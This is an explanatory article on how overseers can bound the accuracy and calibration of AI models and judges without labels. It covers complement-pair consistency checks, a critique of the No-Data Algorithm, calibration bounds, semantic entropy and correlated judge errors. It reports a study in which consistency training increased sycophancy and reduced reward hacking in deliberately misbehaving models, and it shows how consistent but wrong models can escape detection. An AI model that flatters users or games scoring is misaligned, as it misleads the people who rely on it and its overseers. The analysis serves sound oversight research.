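The overseer can't tell from the verdicts which claim in a pair is true, so either one could be marked true in the answer key, independently for each pair. False agreement is 6% if the commonly accepted claim is true in all 84 cases and 90% if it is false in all 84. Both answer keys are consistent with everything the overseer has seen, so these bounds are sharp.

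The models agree on at least one claim in 90 pairs. The overseer can be certain that this agreement includes an error in at least 6 of them (7%), and the real figure is 10 (11%). But the overseer can't rule out that it is 100%, and the same would be true for any two models. The check can prove that agreement is unreliable but can't prove that it is reliable.

### How much the floor caught

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, with between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters, on five datasets. They took each model's verdicts from its output, counting a claim as accepted if the model gave "yes" a probability above one half, and separately from a probe trained on the model's activations to tell true claims from false ones. Training the probes required labels, so only the check is label-free. The researchers built complement pairs for four of the datasets, leaving out TruthfulQA,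 a test of common misconceptions, because pairing its answers would have required the answer key.

Over all five datasets, the outputs of both models in a pair accepted 30.2% of false claims. Much of this came from the models' tendency to answer yes. When the researchers raised the threshold so that outputs accepted as many claims as the probes did, the figure fell to 13.3%, compared with 9.1% for the probes. The probes did better because they were more accurate, although their errors were at least as correlated as those of the outputs. Pairing models from different families reduced false agreement only slightly, from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them.

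The next table shows the share of this false agreement that the floor certified on the four datasets with complement pairs. Geometry of Truth contains simple factual statements, BoolQ contains questions about a passage, RTE contains pairs of texts where the first may imply the second, and IMDB contains film reviews. The mass-mean probe compares a claim's activations with the averages for true and false claims, and the logistic probe is a standard linear classifier.

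| Source of verdicts | Geometry of Truth | BoolQ | RTE | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs, usual threshold | 98% | 74% | 71% | 85% |
| Outputs, accepting as often as the mass-mean probe | 78% | 33% | 30% | 45% |
| Mass-mean probe, trained on one claim per pair | 81% | 20% | 46% | 32% |
| Mass-mean probe, trained on both claims | 77% | 5% | 21% | 34% |
| Logistic probe, trained on one claim per pair | 98% | 62% | 60% | 59% |
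| Logistic probe, trained on both claims | 48% | 37% | 39% | 37% |

The high figures in the first row are partly due to a bias toward answering yes. Two models that answered yes to everything would accept every false claim, and the floor would certify all of their shared error. With that bias removed, the floor certified 30% to 78% of the outputs' shared error. For probes trained on both claims, it certified 5% to 77%. The 5% figure is for the mass-mean probe on BoolQ, where both readings flipped the pair in 73% of false agreements.

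These shares matter more where models have many errors in common. On BoolQ, RTE and IMDB, again with the bias removed, for a typical pair of models, 8% to 37% of what their outputs agreed on was false. The certified floor was 2% to 11%. An overseer would have had proof that the models shared errors, but could have badly underestimated how many.

The guarantee also requires well-formed pairs. If both claims in a pair are true, two models that accept both have made no error, but the floor still counts an error. Of the four datasets, only Geometry of Truth uses real negations. The others use templates, such as the two possible verdicts on a review. In deployment, someone would have to write complements for whatever the model said, which is harder.

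### What happens when models learn to be consistent

In the table, training a probe on both claims of each pair usually lowers the share of false agreement that the floor certifies. The probe learns to give the two claims opposite verdicts, so when it is wrong, it tends to call the true claim false and the false claim true. As a model becomes more consistent, its floor approaches zero, whether or not it becomes more accurate.

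Suppose further training removes all 12 contradictions from the model that contradicted itself on 12 of 100 pairs. The model now makes 12 fewer errors if it always corrected the wrong answer, or 12 more if it always changed the right answer to match the wrong one. The overseer can't tell which happened because it sees no contradictions in either case, and the bounds on the model's accuracy have widened from 6–94% to 0–100%.

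*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) notes that models trained on contradictory text tend to prefer the correct answer, but may not when the errors are consistent with one another. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven consistency training methods on models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. The training usually reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) but tended to increase sycophancy, in this case confirming a user's wrong answer to a math problem. Depending on the method, only 12% to 42% of runs made the models less sycophantic. Their explanation is that consistency training tends to suppress intermittent faults and can reinforce stable ones.

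An overseer might keep some consistency checks out of training and use them only for testing. An experiment by Fluri and colleagues suggests that this could work. They asked GPT-4 for the probabilities of future events, and its forecasts for an event and its opposite seriously contradicted each other in 10.9% of cases. Instructing the model to consider both versions together reduced this to 2.9%. With this instruction, however, serious contradictions between forecasts for paraphrases of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, so the improvement on one check did not extend to the other. Training on many kinds of check at once might generalize better, and then the held-out checks would also find fewer contradictions.

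### The No-Data Algorithm

Consistency checks can prove that a judge is unreliable. *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators* (de Wynter, 2025) proposes the No-Data Algorithm, which is meant to prove trustworthiness instead. The algorithm adapts an idea from cryptography, in which someone shows that they know a secret by answering unpredictable challenges.

The algorithm requires a rubric, which is a list of yes/no criteria, and assumes that some rule turns the results into a label. For example, an essay might pass if it meets at least two of three criteria: it stays on topic, cites a source and keeps to the word limit. The verifier knows the criteria but not the rule. For each essay, the procedure is as follows:

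1. The judge produces a second essay that supposedly deserves the same label for the same reasons, and commits to a label.
2. The verifier picks one of two challenges at random. One asks whether each relevant part of the first essay has a counterpart in the second that gets the same results on every criterion. The other asks whether the two essays as wholes get the same results.
3. If the judge fails the challenge, the essay counts as a failure. If it passes, another round begins, up to a fixed number *r*.

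The share of essays on which the judge survives every round measures how much to trust the judge. According to the paper, a judge that doesn't know the correct labels survives *r* rounds with probability (1/4)^*r*, or 1 in 64 for the three rounds used in the experiments.

That figure is too low even on the paper's own assumptions. In the proof, a cheating judge has prepared for one of two challenges and can pass the other only by luck. The proof multiplies the 1/2 chance of facing the other challenge by a 1/2 chance of getting lucky, but it leaves out the 1/2 chance that the judge faces the challenge it prepared for and passes. The judge's chance of surviving is therefore 3/4 for one round and 27/64, or 42%, for three. More rounds would lower that chance.

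They wouldn't fix a more basic problem, which is that the guarantee assumes any judge able to pass both challenges must know the correct labels. Both challenges compare the second essay with the first without testing the label, so a judge could produce a perfect match every time, give every essay the wrong label, and never fail.

Partial identification gives a general version of this objection. Suppose a judge passes every challenge and 62% of its labels are correct. Now reverse the unknown rule, so that every essay that should have passed should fail, and vice versa. The two situations are observationally equivalent, because the judge behaves the same way and every challenge has the same result, but in the second only 38% of its labels are correct.

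The 62% comes from one of de Wynter's experiments, in which judges labeled strings of zeros and ones. A decision tree, a simple classifier, passed 100% of the challenges, although only 62% of its labels were correct and guessing would get 50%. OpenAI's o3-mini passed 81%, and nearly all of its labels were correct. An overseer who trusted the success rate would have picked the worse judge. De Wynter interprets a high success rate with low accuracy as a sign of an uninformed judge, but an overseer needs the correct labels to know that the accuracy is low.

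The success rate shows whether a judge is applying the verifier's rubric. When de Wynter tested the judges on strings that required a different rubric from the one they had, the decision tree's success rate fell from 100% to 5% and o3-mini's from 81% to 28%. De Wynter warns that the paper's guarantees hold only relative to the rubric. In a more realistic test, GPT-4.1 judged chatbot answers in West Frisian, a language with very little labeled data, and passed about 87% of the challenges with the right rubric and about 1% with the wrong one. GPT-4.1 was also the verifier, and de Wynter had first tuned its prompts on examples labeled by native speakers.

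## What unlabeled confidence shows about calibration

A model can also say how sure it is, for example by giving each claim on a list a probability of being true. The standard measure of how good those probabilities are is **calibration error**. To compute it, take all the claims to which the model gives the same probability *p*, find the share of them that are true, and note the gap between that share and *p*. The calibration error is the average gap over all claims. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, write this as

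error = E |*m*(*p*) − *p*|,

where *m*(*p*) is the share true among claims with stated confidence *p* and E is the average over claims.

An overseer without labels sees each confidence level *p* but not *m*(*p*), the fraction of claims at that level that are true. If the claims are unrelated, *m*(*p*) could be anything from 0 to 1 at each level. The gap between *p* and *m*(*p*) can then be as small as 0, if they are equal, or as large as the greater of *p* (if none of the claims are true) and 1 − *p* (if all of them are). The calibration error can therefore be anything from 0 to the average of max(*p*, 1 − *p*) over the claims. For a model that assigns 0.9 to half the claims and 0.6 to the rest, the range is 0 to 0.75.

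The lower end of this range is always 0, so stated confidence on unrelated claims can't prove that a model is miscalibrated. Stated confidence also can't prove that a model is well calibrated, because either *p* or 1 − *p* is at least 0.5, which means the upper end is never below 0.5. The error is bounded, so it isn't strictly unidentified, but only because a stated confidence of 0.6 can't be off by more than 0.6.

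### What the base rate adds

A model that says 0.9 for every claim has a calibration error between 0 and 0.9. An overseer who learns that 60% of the claims are true can calculate that the error is 0.3.

With several confidence levels, the base rate *b* fixes only the average of *m*(*p*). The average size of the gaps can't be smaller than the size of the average gap, so

error ≥ |*b* − mean confidence|.

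This lower bound is sharp, because the gaps could all be in the same direction. A known base rate can also reduce the upper bound, since the shares can no longer all take their worst values at once.

| Stated confidence | Base rate | Possible calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.9 | unknown | 0 to 0.9 |
| Always 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 and 0.6 equally often | unknown | 0 to 0.75 |
| 0.9 and 0.6 equally often | 0.6 | 0.15 to 0.55 |
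| 0.9 and 0.6 equally often | 0.75 | 0 to 0.4 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The model in the last row is perfectly calibrated and completely uninformative.

When the claims are a model's own answers, the base rate is its truthfulness, which the overseer doesn't know. But the inequality still holds, so the model's truthfulness can't differ from its mean confidence by more than its calibration error. If a model is 80% confident on average and the overseer has good reason to think its calibration error is at most 0.05, the overseer can infer that between 75% and 85% of its answers are true.

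It may be safer to assume only that the model is overconfident. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) reports that on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, stated confidence exceeded accuracy for every model tested. If the same is true of a new model on new questions, its mean confidence is an upper limit on its truthfulness, but checking whether it is true requires labels.

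### Two batches, or a judge

Knowing the base rates of two sets of claims can be enough to identify calibration error, as *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) shows for a stricter version that also checks subgroups. Suppose 80% of the claims in batch A are true and 40% of those in batch B. The model says either 0.9 or 0.5, and it says 0.9 for 50% of batch A and 30% of batch B. Let *t* be the share of true claims that get 0.9 and *f* the share of false claims that do. If these shares are the same in both batches, then

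0.8*t* + 0.2*f* = 0.5 and 0.4*t* + 0.6*f* = 0.3,

which gives *t* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.1. In batch A, 96% of the claims rated 0.9 are therefore true, along with 64% of those rated 0.5, and the calibration error is 0.10. With only batch A and its base rate, the overseer could have said no more than that the error was between 0.1 and 0.4.

The calculation depends on *t* and *f* being the same in both batches. This is the label shift assumption from the flu example, and it would fail if the true claims in batch B were harder to recognize.

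Using another model's verdicts in place of labels runs into a different problem. Suppose a judge approves 60% of the claims that a model rates 0.9. If the judge is always right, the model is overconfident by 0.3. If the judge rejects every false claim but also a third of the true ones, 90% of the claims are true and the model is perfectly calibrated at that level. Hanada and Futami give the correction for a judge that approves a share *a*₁ of true claims and *a*₀ of false ones, at every confidence level:

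*m*(*p*) = (approval rate at *p* − *a*₀) / (*a*₁ − *a*₀).

The overseer needs values for *a*₁ and *a*₀ but generally can't estimate them from a single judge's verdicts. Hanada and Futami note that collecting more verdicts usually doesn't reduce the bias.

### Confidence in complement pairs

Complement pairs supply a base rate for free. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so half of all the claims are.

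Suppose a model gives 0.7 to "the bridge opened before 1930" and 0.5 to "the bridge opened in 1930 or later", and splits every other pair of complementary claims the same way. Its mean confidence is 0.6, but only half the claims are true, because each pair contains exactly one true claim. Its calibration error over all the claims pooled together is therefore at least 0.1, and we can establish this without knowing which claims are true. The error could be as high as 0.6 if every claim rated 0.7 were false.

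This bound uses only averages, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. If the model gives 0.7 and 0.5 to the two claims in half the pairs, and 0.3 and 0.5 in the other half, no pair adds up to 1, but the mean confidence is 0.5 and the lower bound is 0. The model could even be perfectly calibrated across all the pairs, if 70% of the claims rated 0.7 and 30% of the claims rated 0.3 were true. The claims rated 0.5 would then be true 30% of the time in the first half and 70% in the second, or 50% overall. An overseer who computed the bound separately for each half would find an error of at least 0.1 in both.

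### The coherence theorem

Probabilities that break the rules of probability, like 0.7 for a statement and 0.5 for its negation, are **incoherent**. Bruno de Finetti showed in 1974 that a forecaster who gives incoherent probabilities could always have given others that score better, whatever the outcome. Predd, Osherson and colleagues proved a general version in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007).

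The theorem concerns proper scoring rules, under which forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they state the probability they believe. For example, under squared error, which is proper, someone who thinks an event has a 60% chance expects a penalty of 0.24 if they say 0.6 and 0.2425 if they say 0.65. Absolute error isn't proper, because the same exaggeration lowers their expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47.

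The theorem is that, under any continuous proper scoring rule, every incoherent forecast has a coherent alternative with a lower total penalty whatever the outcome, and no coherent forecast has an alternative that does at least as well in every outcome.

For the bridge, the rival under squared error is 0.6 and 0.4:

| True claim | Penalty for 0.7 and 0.5 | Penalty for 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Opened before 1930 | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 |
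| Opened in 1930 or later | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

Changing the forecast from (0.7, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4) reduces the squared error by 0.02 whichever outcome is true, which follows from Pythagoras's theorem. The two probabilities are the coordinates of a point on a plane. The possible truths are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts lie on the line between them. The point on that line closest to (0.7, 0.5) is (0.6, 0.4), at a squared distance of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The segment joining the two forecasts meets the line at a right angle, so the incoherent forecast's squared distance from each truth is 0.02 greater than the coherent forecast's.

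The guarantee applies to this rival, not to coherent forecasts in general. Changing the forecast to 0.1 and 0.9 would also make it coherent, but would raise the penalty from 0.34 to 1.62 if the bridge opened before 1930.

Coherence doesn't imply calibration either. A model that gives 0.7 and 0.3 to the claims in every pair is coherent. But if only 20% of the claims it rates 0.7 are true, its calibration error is 0.5. Without labels, the error could be anything from 0 to 0.7. Correcting the original incoherent forecasts to 0.6 and 0.4 is certain to reduce the squared error, but it also widens the bounds on calibration error from 0.1–0.6 to 0–0.6, so the overseer can no longer prove that the forecasts are miscalibrated.

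### Does incoherence predict bad forecasts?

If incoherent models also tend to be inaccurate, an overseer could use incoherence as a warning sign. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested for this tendency in forecasts of future events, which can't be labeled until later. They devised ten checks, including whether the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1. Another, the conditional check, is whether the probability of P times the probability of Q given P equals the probability of both P and Q.

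They measured each violation by how much money a trader could be sure of making from it. Someone who sold a $1 bet on each bridge claim at the model's prices would collect $1.20 and pay out $1. The paper assumes a market that adjusts its prices as people trade, which for an event given probability *x* and a negation given probability *y* leads to a violation of

−2 log(√(*x*(1 − *y*)) + √((1 − *x*)*y*)).

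If a model gives an event a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.5, the inconsistency score is about 0.043. In the paper, a score of 0.01 or more counts as a failure, and probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 would score roughly 0.01. OpenAI's o1-mini failed this negation check more than half the time.

Paleka and colleagues then compared inconsistency with the Brier score, the average squared error of a forecast, for forecasters built on eight language models. They used questions from prediction markets and questions generated from news articles, all with known outcomes. Overall inconsistency correlated with the Brier score at 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and on how they measured inconsistency. The conditional check correlated most strongly, at 0.69 to 0.92. The negation check was much less reliable. Its correlation was 0.60 or more on the market questions but negative on the news questions,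 as low as −0.36.

Some of this correlation probably reflects general ability, since better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on MMLU also correlated with the Brier score, at 0.55 on market questions and 0.38 on news questions. The models are from 2024, and according to the paper, later ones may not follow the same pattern. A correlation across a handful of models doesn't bound a new model's error. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation check, the paraphrase check and one other, even though its forecasts carry no information about the outcomes.

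Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve GPT-4o-mini's forecasts by generating related questions and correcting its answers to make them coherent. The corrected forecasts were more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but not reliably on other checks, and they weren't reliably more accurate. This is consistent with the coherence theorem, which guarantees a lower *total* penalty over a set of related questions. Their method kept only the corrected answer to the original question, which can get worse. In the bridge example, if the bridge opened before 1930, lowering the probability of that claim from 0.7 to 0.6 raises its penalty from 0.09 to 0.16, and the total falls because the penalty on the other claim falls by more.

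### When disagreement equals error

If an overseer can assume that a group of models is calibrated, the overseer can estimate their error rate from how often they disagree. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers several times, varying details such as the starting weights or the training images, and counted how often two runs labeled new images differently. On the CIFAR-10 dataset, runs that differed only in starting weights were wrong on 33.7% of images on average and disagreed on 30.7%. Runs trained on different images were wrong on 34.1% and disagreed on 35.4%. Two classifiers that are each wrong on a third of the images could disagree on anywhere from none to two-thirds of them.

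The explanation treats the share of runs that give an answer as the group's confidence in it. On yes/no questions where 80% of runs say yes, two randomly chosen runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. If the group is calibrated, yes is correct for 80% of these questions, and 20% of runs get those wrong. No is correct for the other 20%, and 80% of runs get those wrong. The average error is therefore 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 32%. The same calculation works at every confidence level, so a calibrated group's overall disagreement equals its overall error.

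If yes is correct for only 60% of the questions, the runs still disagree 32% of the time, but their average error is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 44%. In the worst case, every run gives the same wrong answer, so there is no disagreement and the error is 100%.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, objected that the argument is circular, because the overseer wants to avoid labels but needs them to check that the group is calibrated on the new data, and anyone with those labels could measure the error directly. Assuming that calibration carries over from old data is also risky. Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that they were less well calibrated on the images they disagreed about more, and that calibration was even worse on a dataset with a somewhat different mix of images. In the final version of their paper, Jiang and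 colleagues added a caveat about the need for labels, though they thought it might be safe to assume calibration on data like the training data.

The method worked well in several of their experiments, and Kirsch and Gal also found that error rose almost linearly with disagreement, but they argue that calibration doesn't explain this success. Both papers also prove an inequality that may be more useful to an overseer. The error and disagreement rates can differ by at most a version of calibration error that counts every answer option. If outside evidence shows that this calibration error is at most 0.05, a disagreement rate of 30% means an error rate between 25% and 35%.

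### Answers that vary and answers that don't

The theorem also covers answers sampled repeatedly from a single model. A common way to measure how much such answers vary is **semantic entropy**, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed to detect some kinds of false answers. It works with meanings because "1932" and "It opened in 1932" are the same answer. *HalluScan* (2026) describes the procedure as follows. A language model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*, the semantic entropy is

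−Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ.

If a model answers a question about a bridge ten times and gives 1932 six times, 1934 three times and 1937 once, the semantic entropy of its answers is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if they were all different.

An overseer can use this sort of variation to detect overconfidence without looking up the date. At most one of the three dates is correct, so at most 60% of the ten answers are correct. If the model said it was 90% sure each time, it was overconfident by at least 30 percentage points on this question.

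Low entropy doesn't show whether answers are correct. If all ten answers are 1932, they could all be right or all be wrong. *HalluScan* says low entropy suggests "factual grounding", but Farquhar and colleagues designed the measure to detect only confabulations, their term for wrong answers that are also arbitrary. They explicitly treated confidently wrong answers as a separate phenomenon, as *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) points out.

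In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the detector based on semantic entropy failed on self-consistent errors, for which that entropy is about zero. Asking the model whether its answer was true worked somewhat better. Given one right and one wrong answer, this method picked out the wrong one 53% to 75% of the time when the error was self-consistent, compared with 67% to 85% for other errors. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) combines entropy with a probe that predicts correctness, but training the probe requires labeled examples.

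### How often leading models guess

Tests with an answer key show that leading models differ greatly in how they respond to questions they can't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* consists of factual questions that models may decline to answer. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate doesn't measure calibration error, but a model that guesses on most questions it can't answer correctly acts more confident than it should.

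At the start of November 2026, the lowest rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor.

A model that knows more doesn't necessarily guess less. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) of 46. It therefore got about 22% of the questions wrong, which is roughly two-thirds of those it didn't get right. The same share was 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Together with its net score of 54, this implies that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong.

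Without the answer key, an overseer could see only how often each model attempted an answer. Leaving partial answers aside, that was about 63% of the time for Carbon and 90% for Fable 5.1. Any number of those attempts could have been wrong, so the hallucination rate could have been anywhere from 0 to 63% for Carbon and from 0 to 90% for Fable 5.1.

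## What follows if models err independently

Doctors who examine the same patient can disagree, and often nobody can establish who is right. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates in such cases, assuming that the observers' errors were conditionally independent given the patient's true condition. The same model works for judges and claims, and can turn unlabeled verdicts into exact accuracies. The bounds on judges' accuracy in earlier sections were wide because judges could share any mistake there.

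The EM algorithm starts with a guess at the correct answers, such as the majority verdict, and uses it to estimate how often each observer errs. It then revises the answers, giving more weight to observers who seem more reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. For three judges and a balanced list of yes/no claims, we can calculate the estimates by hand.

### Three agreement rates, three accuracies

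If half the claims on a list are true and each judge calls half the list true, then each judge is as accurate on true claims as on false ones. This is because a judge must accept one false claim for every true claim it rejects.

Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the accuracies of two judges. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their errors are independent, their agreement rate is

*A*₁₂ = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂).

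This becomes simpler if we write *r* = 2*a* − 1, which is 1 for a judge that is always right, 0 for one that flips a coin and −1 for one that is always wrong. Multiplying out gives

2*A*₁₂ − 1 = *r*₁*r*₂.

If the judges agree on 74% of claims, *r*₁*r*₂ is 0.48. This doesn't determine *r*₁ and *r*₂ individually, but if both judges do better than chance, each is between 74% and 100% accurate, and their average accuracy is between 84.6% and 87%. Without independence, the same agreement rate allows any average from 13% to 87%.

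A third judge provides the missing equations. Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of claims, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%. Then

*r*₁*r*₂ = 0.48, *r*₁*r*₃ = 0.32 and *r*₂*r*₃ = 0.24.

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives *r*₁² = 0.64. If *r*₁ is 0.8, then *r*₂ is 0.6 and *r*₃ is 0.4, so we can work out that the judges are 90%, 80% and 70% accurate without checking any of the claims.

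Three judges are also enough when the base rate is unknown and each judge's accuracy may differ between true and false claims. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* explains this by counting. Three yes/no verdicts can form eight patterns, whose frequencies add up to 1, so the data provide seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns, which are the base rate and each judge's accuracy on true claims and on false ones.

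### The mirror solution

The equation *r*₁² = 0.64 also has the solution *r*₁ = −0.8. The other two values then become −0.6 and −0.4, and the judges are 10%, 20% and 30% accurate. Reversing every entry in the answer key gives these same accuracies. The judges still agree equally often, and their errors are still independent.

*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) proves that two candidate solutions also remain in the general case with seven unknowns. Choosing between them requires a further assumption. In the example, the three values of *r* must have the same sign because every product is positive, so it is enough to assume that one particular judge does better than chance. This assumption is usually reasonable, but it could fail on questions chosen because they mislead people, such as whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon.

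### The same verdicts without independence

Now suppose that judge 1 is always right. Each other judge's accuracy is then its rate of agreement with judge 1, so the three accuracies are 100%, 74% and 66%. If the errors of judges 2 and 3 were independent, they would agree on 58% of claims. They agree on 62%, so their errors must be slightly correlated, at about 0.10. These assumptions fit the frequency of every pattern of verdicts, as well as the three agreement rates.

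| Assumption | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, judge 1 better than chance | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Independent errors, judge 1 worse than chance | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Judge 1 always right | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Majority always right | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| None | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

All of these are observationally equivalent, and more claims would not help an overseer choose among them.

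Judges' verdicts can sometimes show that their errors are not independent. If judge 1 agreed with each of the other two on 80% of claims, and those two agreed with each other on 60%, the formula would give judge 1 an accuracy of 117%. Corrada-Emmanuel uses impossible results like this to reject groups of judges whose errors are too correlated. On test datasets, the groups that were not rejected sometimes gave estimates within about 1% of the truth, but he reports that even small correlations remain a challenge.

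The three-judge formula shows why. Suppose judge 1 is 90% accurate and the other two are 55% accurate. If shared mistakes raise the agreement between judges 2 and 3 by one percentage point, from 50.5% to 51.5%, the formula puts judge 1's accuracy at 73% instead of 90%. It also overestimates judges 2 and 3, because it treats their shared mistakes as evidence of accuracy. In the earlier example, where all three judges were well above chance, the same extra point would lower the estimate for judge 1 only to 88%.

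### Medical tests without a gold standard

Medical researchers have faced this problem for decades, because a definitive test (a "gold standard") may be too expensive or dangerous to use on everyone. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, found that two tests are enough to estimate the error rates of both if researchers apply them to two populations, where the disease is more common in one than in the other. The tests must err independently, and each must have the same error rates in both populations.

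Hui and Walter's example uses two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine. The data covered 555 people in a US school district and 1,322 people in a study at a Missouri sanatorium. From the test results alone, they estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 72% of the second had the disease, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis proven by bacterial culture, the Mantoux had missed 3.0% and the Tine 3.3%. The close match is a little surprising, because both tests measured a reaction in the skin of the arm, and Hui and Walter thought independence reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test.

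An overseer could try the same design by having two judges grade answers from a weak model and a strong one. But the strong model's false answers may be harder to spot, in which case the judges' error rates would differ between the two sets of answers.

Medical tests can violate independence in several ways. Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis*, point out that several tests may miss the same mild infections, and that an unrelated condition can trigger false positives on tests with a similar biological basis. Similarly, judges can make the same errors when questions are hard or when they share a popular misconception.

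Statisticians responded by building dependence into their models. In one such model, each patient has a hidden characteristic that makes every test more or less likely to come out positive. In another, some patients are classified correctly by every test, and errors on the rest are independent. However, Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that choosing the wrong form of dependence can bias the estimates of both error rates and prevalence. With only a few tests, models with different forms of dependence may fit the results equally well. According to Koukounari and colleagues, researchers have found it very difficult to tell these two models apart with ten or fewer tests, though the models' estimates can differ substantially.

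Standard checks for shared errors can flag the wrong tests. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated four tests in 504 scenarios, with shared errors on diseased patients for tests 1 and 2 and independent errors for tests 3 and 4. They then fitted a model that assumed all four tests erred independently, and looked for pairs whose results were more or less correlated than the model predicted. The check flagged a pair only 12.1% of the time for tests 1 and 2, but 64.9% of the time for tests 3 and 4. This probably happened because the model already accounted for the extra agreement between tests 1 and 2 by overestimating their accuracy. It typically overstated, by about nine percentage points, the share of diseased patients they caught.

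According to NIH's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, Albert and Dodd later found that checking even a small percentage of cases against a gold standard makes the estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence.

### How often models share errors

The evidence so far is that language models don't err independently. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. Across 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, the figures were 60% and 33%. Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, which have no publicly stated connection, matched on 99.9% of the questions both got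 wrong.

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more correlated errors, even after adjusting for developer and architecture. This is a problem for an overseer who assumes that judges err independently, since they would naturally pick the most accurate judges available.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* found something similar in newer models that judged which of two responses was better. Its main panel had ten judges, made up of five small open-weight models with two prompts each. The average correlation ρ between two judges' errors was 0.21. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

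*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5.

With this correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent judges, or about five. The formula describes how precise a panel's average is, but it doesn't predict how accurate the panel's majority vote will be. Three frontier judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, had a correlation of 0.56 and were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. But each was over 90% accurate, and their majority vote was right on 93% of 400 pairs, compared with 60% for the ten open-weight judges.

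On 300 pairs from a dataset about safety, the three frontier judges were 71% accurate on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. If three judges had exactly those figures, any two of them would agree on about 84% of pairs. An overseer who assumed their errors were independent and applied the three-judge formula would estimate their accuracy at 91% instead of 71%.

A very different kind of judge may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied Jev, a classifier that gives probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts and writes no text. On the verdicts where Jev was most confidently wrong, three language models made the same error 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent.

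Some of these shared errors may be faults in the answer key, since judges who all answer a mislabeled item correctly will all be marked wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch's key consisted largely of human ratings, and the raters may have followed unstated conventions that the judges didn't know. Of the ten hardest questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, two asked about a document that the models hadn't been given and one contained a misprint. But faulty questions can't explain most of the overlap in that benchmark, where models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

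If the benchmark's 15 models had erred independently, their majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time instead of 84%. The paper concludes that voting doesn't help, because the best single model did better. That conclusion is a little harsh, since the average model scored only 75% and an overseer without the answer key wouldn't have known which model was best.

### When a panel chooses well

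Some evidence also favors panels. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had Qwen3-235B write 12 solutions to each problem and compared ways of choosing among them. One was to take the most common answer among the 12. Another was to have four models from different families each solve the problem once, without seeing the 12 solutions, and take their most common answer.

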